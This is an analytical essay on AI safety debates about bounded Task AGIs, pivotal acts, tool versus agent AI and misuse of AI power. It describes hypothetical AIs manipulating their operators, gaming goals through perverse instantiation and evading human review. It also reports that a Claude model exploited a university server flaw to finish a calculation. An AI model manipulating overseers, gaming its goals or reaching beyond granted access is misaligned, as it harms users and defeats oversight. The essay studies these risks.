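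Yudkowsky agreed that theorem proving might be fairly safe. He said that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would drop everything else and pursue it. But scientists also have to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments that distinguish between them. Alignment research seemed to him a worse task for an AI than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to think about AI code and model human psychology in detail.

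Ngo then described a planner that receives a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation. It reasons about consequences, but it does not choose its words to bring anything about. Yudkowsky accepted that this design makes sense and might be somewhat safer. However, training might not produce it, and a plan that would kill the operators in the hypothetical situation might also kill them in reality. If someone enters the actual world as the hypothetical situation, the planner produces plans for the actual world, and one more line of code could carry them out.

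Ngo was right that writing a plan differs from pursuing a goal. A system that only writes plans has no reason to resist shutdown while it waits for the next question. But this makes people safer only if they can tell a good plan from a lethal one. Ngo hoped that training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to design nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators.

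They also discussed pivotal acts that rely on governments. Ngo suggested that AI could help the United States and China monitor AGI projects, or produce demonstrations alarming enough to make leaders slow development. Yudkowsky thought the first was politically unrealistic. The second, he said, required superhuman persuasion, which was about the worst skill to try to align. He partly conceded to Carl Shulman, another participant, who pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain. The two agreed that if the world lost this supply chain, rebuilding it would take more than two years but no more than ten. Governments might therefore be able to delay AGI by years without an AGI's help, if they were willing to enforce restrictions on chips.

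Ngo finished the debate with a higher estimate of the risk, because the government measures he had hoped for would take more competent effort than he had assumed. But he found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected. In another conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares had suggested that one crux was whether "non-scary cognition" could end the period of danger.

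### Gradual progress

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) rejected the idea that anyone needs a single decisive act. It argued that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger bit by bit by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Christiano thought that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs would already have transformed research or killed people in less exotic ways. He also thought that AIs could have an enormous effect by being fast and cheap, well before they understood most of the world better than people do.

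Christiano also disputed the claim that people could not check an AI's proposals. He argued that in almost every field of research, it is much easier to verify an idea than to come up with it. This is a good reason to expect help from AI with proofs and software, where a mistake usually shows up in a test, but a weaker reason to trust a plan for the whole world, which people cannot try out first.

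He called the search for pivotal acts unnecessary and harmful. An AI laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political influence had a better chance, although he admitted that such a policy would be unusually successful by historical standards.

In a separate debate in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI progress is gradual. Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, and said that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. They later recorded their probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July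 2025. This result favors Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, because he had also thought it unlikely.

A decisive act could still be needed even if AI progress is gradual. Christiano expected years, or possibly months, to pass between AI having a large impact and the world becoming unrecognizable, and he agreed that AI takeover could be abrupt. A comment under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a mixed case in which AI improves predictably up to the level of an autonomous researcher and then jumps to superintelligence. Developers would find it hard to stop just before the jump. Christiano's route also requires safety work to keep pace at every stage and in every leading laboratory, while a pivotal act would have to succeed only once.

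### Why agents tend to win

A bounded AI also has to compete with AIs without such bounds. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave two reasons to expect systems like Karnofsky's Tool AI to lose.

The first is that agents are more useful. People do not want excellent directions to a place if a car can take them there. A human who approves every decision also slows the process down. If the human takes up a fraction h of the time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. For example, a trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can never run more than twice as fast. Human checks may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007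 players increasingly lost through human mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool can do, since it can always refrain from acting, and it can also choose what to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. Medical trials similarly work better when researchers can adjust them as results come in, by stopping early when the answer is clear or assigning more patients to the treatments they are least sure about.

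Many of the choices in Gwern's second argument, such as which part of an image to examine closely, take place inside a computation. They require no long-term goals, and a Task AGI can make them while it works on an order. The argument from usefulness is a bigger problem for a Task AGI, because its operators must approve its plans. But the delay depends on how many approvals it needs. An AI that trades stocks cannot wait for a human thousands of times a day, whereas a project with a lead of several months could take a week to check one plan.

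Even a system that only gives advice may lead its users to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that looks for the best plan using all its owner's resources. The AI itself is one of the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. Developers also have commercial reasons to build agents, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

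### The pseudo-genie

Christiano had raised the problem of human delay years earlier, in the comments on Arbital. An operator who needs AI advice to make a decision must also instruct the advisers, who may need advisers of their own. Suppose every AI needs one human answer and consults ten other AIs. An AI with three levels of advisers below it then needs 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 human answers. Christiano's solution was the modified genie he called a pseudo-genie, which usually predicts its operator's instructions and only occasionally asks for them.

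He claimed that only wrong predictions could make it more dangerous than the original genie, and that if the operator behaves sensibly, the predictions would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He set aside one exception, where the AI predicts absurd instructions because it believes it is in a simulation in which a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the operator.

Yudkowsky (2015) accepted a weaker version of this claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", but he had several doubts. If the AI consults a human only once in a hundred rounds, that human may answer differently from someone who has seen the other ninety-nine. A prediction can also be reasonable given the data and still seem absurd to a person. Suppose an operator looks into nine barrels that the AI cannot see into, and reports red balls in each. The AI sensibly predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, but the operator can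 see that the balls in it are white.

Small errors could also add up. Suppose the operator has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round. An AI that always predicts the most likely response will never predict an objection, but a real operator would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of raising at least one in 100 rounds. The AI could instead predict an objection at random 1% of the time, but the objections might then come in the wrong rounds.

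Yudkowsky expected most genies worth building to predict people too poorly at the most critical moments. A behaviorist genie, for example, knows little about minds by design, so it cannot decide in its operator's place. Language models make Christiano's position more plausible for everyday work because they are good at guessing what users want. They still make bad guesses, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with its false homicide tip. That mistake did little harm, but a similar one during a pivotal act might be impossible to undo.

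### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to both the Sovereign and the Task AGI. In this model, people get superhuman abilities from a large collection of AI systems, each doing a bounded job with bounded time and resources. To develop a drug, for example, one service might propose molecules, another predict their side effects and a third design the trials, while people choose among the results. The collection is general because some services develop new ones. No single system needs long-term goals, as a Sovereign does, or an understanding of the whole project, as a Task AGI might.

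Christiano similarly expected that early AIs would learn small tasks with quick feedback, and that people would combine those tasks into large projects. If so, nobody would have to train an AI on something as large and dangerous as building nanotechnology.

The usual objection is that integrated agents would outcompete the services. A single agent can apply what it learns in one part of a job to all the others, and can revise the whole plan when circumstances change. Services have to pass their results to one another, and having people coordinate them causes the delays that Gwern described. If another service does the coordinating, it may need the strong planning that the model was supposed to avoid. In the 2021 conversations, Soares argued that if humans and an AI succeed by repeatedly revising a plan together, they are still doing what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism.

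Drexler did not claim that services would make agents harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his remark that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post adds that anyone who can build an aligned AGI can probably build a misaligned agent by the same methods, whether or not tools are among its parts. Drexler hoped that people would by then have superhuman services to help them deal with such agents. Today's AI only partly resembles what he described. Developers often divide work among teams of agents with limited jobs, but the same general model can usually do any of those jobs.

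### Evidence from 2026

Ngo had imagined an AI scientist that works well for hours or days but loses track over a week or a month, because nobody trained it to work for longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something close to this, called a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At this rate, 27 hours would grow tenfold in a year to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

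This growth is evidence against the hope that AIs will stay limited to short tasks by default, and it is what we would expect if Gwern is right. It also supports Christiano's view, because the models have become useful for AI research without a catastrophe so far. On coding and optimization, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. But a long software task with a checkable answer is very different from a plan that must succeed against opposition in the world, so we can't tell from time horizons how much planning a pivotal act would take.

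The year's mathematical results do not settle whether a bounded AI can be powerful enough. AI systems solved several famous open problems, which fits Ngo's forecast of superhuman theorem provers. But Yudkowsky had written in 2021 that he was "pretty fine with" an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. He did not extend this to an AI that could design nanomachines, because of the two, only nanomachines offered a path to a pivotal act.

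The kind of AI that produces such proofs is more informative. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude settled a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Claude models also write software, and one of them exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation. Advanced mathematical skill has not been confined to narrow theorem provers, which fits Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars. But developers train these models on all of these skills, so this doesn't show that training on mathematics alone would have produced a model that can hack.

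METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Christiano can point out that these models are already very useful and probably not yet catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky can answer that, like the weak systems he describes, they are safe because their capabilities are limited, and that nobody has used them to stop other developers from building something worse.

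## Risks from the orders: misread commands and misused power

Even if a Task AGI stops on time and is strong enough for a pivotal act, it may misread its operators' orders, or carry them out as intended for operators who should not have that power. Better engineering can make misreading less likely, but it does not stop misuse. Bostrom made this point even about oracles, which only answer questions. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, an oracle "might be misused, even if it works as intended".

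### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom calls an extreme misreading "perverse instantiation", in which the AI meets its goal's stated criteria but violates the intentions of the people who set the goal. In his example, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent grins.

The order to paint all cars pink can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the operators define success by photographs in which every car looks pink. In all the examples they give the AI, the cars that look pink are painted pink, so the examples don't distinguish painting cars pink from making them look pink in photographs. The AI discovers that white paint is cheaper and that white cars look pink under pink light. It paints the cars white, installs the lights and gets a perfect score. The operators never thought to forbid this, and a more capable AI would find more such loopholes.

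Training examples often fit several goals. In one case on Arbital, an AI learns from photographs of forests, but the photographer took all the pictures with camouflaged tanks on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days. The AI might learn to recognize tanks, sunny days or bright pixels, and bright pixels are the simplest. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to notice that more than one simple concept fits and to ask which one the user meant.

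He also suggested "conservative" concepts, which cover the examples and as little else as possible. An AI shown twenty burritos would make another very similar one, without needing to see a poisoned burrito labeled as a mistake. Christiano answered that this restriction would put an AI at a disadvantage against less cautious ones. He thought an ordinary learning system would find the safe burritos by itself if its trainers had a reliable way to judge burritos, though he admitted that developing such a method would require solving several big research problems.

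Perverse instantiation can happen even when an AI understands what people want. Bostrom's AI may know that nobody wanted paralyzed faces and paralyze them anyway because its goal is smiles. Today's language models would be unlikely to misunderstand an order to paint cars pink, but that understanding alone does not rule out perverse instantiation.

### Previews and questions

Bostrom considered a safeguard called a "genie with a preview", which shows its operators the likely outcome before it carries out a command. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* adds that users should be able to check the plan by asking further questions. This would probably be enough for the cars, because the operators would read that the AI intended to buy white paint and pink lamps and would refuse.

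A plan for a pivotal act would be much harder to preview. Soares has argued that such a plan is more like a tree than a story. An AI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments, and use the results to decide how to make a protein factory and later nanomachines. Nobody can preview the later steps, because they depend on experiments the AI has not yet run. Operators who approve the plan therefore trust the AI to choose well at every branch. They could demand a new preview at each branch, but this would bring back the delays that make a bounded AI uncompetitive.

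The AI could make checking easier by understanding its operators better. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AIs by how much they understand:

1. The AI knows nothing about what people want. Told to cure a patient's cancer, it may propose a cure that kills the patient, and the operators have to veto it.
2. It knows which things people care about, such as health, so its plan includes sealing the blood vessels it cuts.
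3. It knows what the operators believe, and reports where it expects something that they do not.
4. It can predict what people want from a detailed model of their psychology.
5. It notices when more knowledge might change the operators' minds, and warns them.
6. It does what they would have asked for if they were as smart as the AI. If it does this for everyone, its goal is CEV.

An AI at the third level would report the pink lamps without being asked, because it would know that the operators expected pink paint. But each step up the list also creates new dangers. Operators may stop checking an AI that is nearly always right, but one that understands 99% of orders correctly will still misread about ten in a thousand. Arbital contrasts this with a success rate of 99.999999%, at which the chance of any misreading in a thousand orders would be about 1 in 100,000.

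An AI's questions can also do harm. An AI at the fifth level might tell its operators that if they were smarter, they would want to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, and ask whether they find that argument valid. If it searches for considerations that would change their minds, it may find one that persuades them without being a good reason.

The AI may have an incentive to influence its orders. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, pointed out that a Task AGI will by default expect more success when its users give it easier instructions. An AI told to paint cars, for example, would be more likely to succeed if it persuaded its operators to settle for the cars in one town. This incentive makes the AI's own account of its plan less trustworthy, and the danger grows as the AI learns more about the people reading it.

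### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie is an attempt to avoid this danger by keeping the AI ignorant of minds. The genie could model people only in ways its designers had approved. The name refers to behaviorist psychologists, such as B. F. Skinner, who studied what people do and avoided discussing what goes on in their heads.

According to Arbital, this restriction might make the AI less able to deceive or manipulate its programmers, and less likely to simulate people in such detail that the simulations were themselves conscious. If the restriction also covered AI minds, the AI would find it harder to improve itself and could not reason about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe.

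One way to limit how an AI models minds is to have it detect when a problem is about to require such a model, and then use only an approved one. Another is to build an AI that cannot improve itself, with algorithms its designers know and abilities they have chosen. The first design needs a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modeling a human, including when it models any of the many things that humans partly affect. Even an AI that paints cars has to predict when their owners will drive them away. In the second design, human monitors could approve each new subject, but an AI that asked once per second would send them 86,400 requests a day.

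The restriction also makes the AI worse at understanding orders. A behaviorist genie could reach the second level of the hierarchy, since its designers could give it a list of things that people care about, but the third level requires a model of what the operators believe. The operators would therefore have to check its plans more carefully, with less help from the AI. An AI can also mislead people without understanding them. If its training rewards whatever people approve, it may learn by trial and error which descriptions get approval.

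Christiano thought the idea was so unlikely to matter that it wasn't worth working on until researchers ran out of more urgent problems. Developers have since moved in the opposite direction by training their leading models on vast amounts of human writing. This training makes the models good at understanding requests, but it could also make them good at manipulation.

### Moral hazard

As Yudkowsky admitted on Arbital, the moral hazard of a Task AGI lasts as long as people use it, because its operators can misuse it with any new order. A Sovereign's makers stop giving orders once it is running. Suppose, for illustration, that the operators of a Task AGI have a 2% chance of misusing it each year. The chance that they misuse it within 20 years is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

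Solving the problem of misread commands could make misuse more likely. Arbital notes that people whose wishes come true immediately, without effort or danger, may face additional moral hazard.

Well-meaning operators could also make bad judgments. Wei Dai has suggested that AI might give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer them philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. One defender of limited AI replied that highly competent and careful people would use it only to gain the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects, with as little disruption as possible. Such limited use would make bad judgment less likely to cause a disaster, but everyone else would still depend on the operators' judgment.

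Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine deliberate misuse in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI can do their work, a small group may no longer need their cooperation. Davidson and his coauthors identify three main risk factors: AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders, secret loyalties that others cannot detect, and exclusive access to powerful AI.

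A Task AGI built for a pivotal act could have two of these risk factors by design. It follows its operators' orders, and under the plan they would have it before anyone else does. Davidson and his coauthors recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, have it audited for secret loyalties, and share access to its capabilities among several institutions. A rule against coups would require a Task AGI to judge which orders are legitimate, though this would not make it a Sovereign. A pivotal act would be a hard case, since shutting down other people's AI projects by force looks a lot like what the rule would forbid.

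### A kind of world government

Mitchell Porter, who had hoped to complete the theory of CEV before AGI arrives, argued to Bensinger that anyone who used a limited AGI to stop everyone else from building unsafe AGI would become "a kind of world government". Destroying GPUs would not be enough forever, because people can compute in other ways, so the operators would have to keep intervening. They would also be tempted to intervene in matters unrelated to AI. Porter doubted that such an arrangement would be stable, even if the operators were the UN Security Council.

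Bensinger replied that going straight to CEV takes just as much control over the world, but leaves less time to decide where to steer it. The operators of a Task AGI could first debate with the rest of humanity whether CEV is a good idea and which version is best. They could also carry out CEV early if it turned out to be easy. He acknowledged that there would be serious risks and moral hazards whether a company, a government or an international body ran the AGI, but he thought it better to face them than to let everyone die.

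Bensinger is right that launching a CEV Sovereign is also a seizure of power. But if it worked, its makers would give up that power immediately, whereas the operators of a Task AGI would keep it while they reflected. Bensinger counts this time for reflection as an advantage, but power can corrupt the operators during it. Which risk is worse depends on how likely a hurried CEV is to fail, and Bensinger thought failure far more likely than Porter did.

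In his 2017 talk, Soares argued that people should not focus on the danger of the wrong humans building AGI until the right humans could get good results from it. He said that if someone gave him a box that could find an input to make any mathematical function extremely large, he would know how to use it to cause a random catastrophe, but not how to do any good. Until researchers solved this problem, he thought, developers would produce equally bad outcomes whether their intentions were good or bad.

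This is a reason to work on control first, but not a reason to worry less about a Task AGI that works. Such an AGI does what its operators intend, so their intentions would matter a great deal. Soares later argued that, in this case, a small group that ends the danger must not decide how the future goes, and should hand the question to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He wrote that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their morals in place for all time. He was reassured that the serious alignment researchers he knew wanted to avoid such an outcome. But those researchers may not give the orders, since executives or governments could take control of a project once its power became obvious.

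### Critch's objection to pivotal acts

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a plan to shut down all other AGI projects does harm long before anyone can carry it out. He was objecting to plans that use force, which for him included hacking competitors, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, running mass media campaigns against them and threatening them.

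An organization with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world. Critch expected these people to have trouble cooperating with outsiders and, as the team grew, to distrust one another. If they ever had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them. Other companies would learn of the plan, for instance from departing staff, and would race harder to get AGI first because they feared for their property and even their physical safety.

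Critch agreed that one safe AGI would not protect the world if other projects built unsafe ones, but he denied that the first developer must therefore stop them itself. He thought the developer's AI would probably show surprising abilities before it reached AGI, and that the company could demonstrate these to influential outsiders and help them regulate the technology. He also supported developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, as long as AGI companies were not the ones planning to use them.

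One reader replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". The reader thought supporters of pivotal acts had considered regulation but were much more pessimistic about persuading institutions such as the UN to act.

Critch developed his alternative two months later in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He still wanted the world to change direction, but through many institutions. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch thought a process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece and would cause less alarm. He did not claim that a process would succeed, and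 he set aside the question of whether his example would be enough.

Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Other commenters pointed out that a system complex enough to recognize rogue AI could probably be hacked, and that a false alarm might mean an attack on equipment in China or Russia.

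These questions show that sharing the work among many institutions does not remove the problem of power, because someone still has to decide what counts as rogue AI. But they do not answer Critch's complaint about intentions, because a plan for a pivotal act can damage trust and speed up the race even if nobody has a better plan. Critch's supporters, however, had still not named an adequate process. A researcher who disliked the idea of pivotal acts compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection rather than one heroic intervention. Bensinger thought such general lessons from other complex systems were of little use for understanding AGI, which has no real precedent.

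### MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI has since put forward a much more detailed plan that does not depend on an AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two other members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

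The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips, and inspectors would check how their owners used them. The coalition would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take other steps to disrupt their work.

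The coalition would also restrict some AI research. Better algorithms have been reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. After five years at this rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, below the level that requires monitoring.

This proposal is close to the kind of process Critch wanted, and it answers many of Yudkowsky's questions about who would do what. It also reverses the original plan's order, since governments would stop the race before anyone had built a Task AGI that could stop it. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. They also warn that limiting training would not be enough once existing models could do much of the work of AI research. That point may be near, since models already match skilled people on many of METR's coding and optimization tasks.

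Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They consider the present course more dangerous, because if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. The estimate is rough, but the worry applies equally to the operators of a Task AGI. The agreement would also concentrate power, because the United States and China would initially be the only members of its governing council. However, control over chips and research would give them much less power than a superintelligence that follows their orders.
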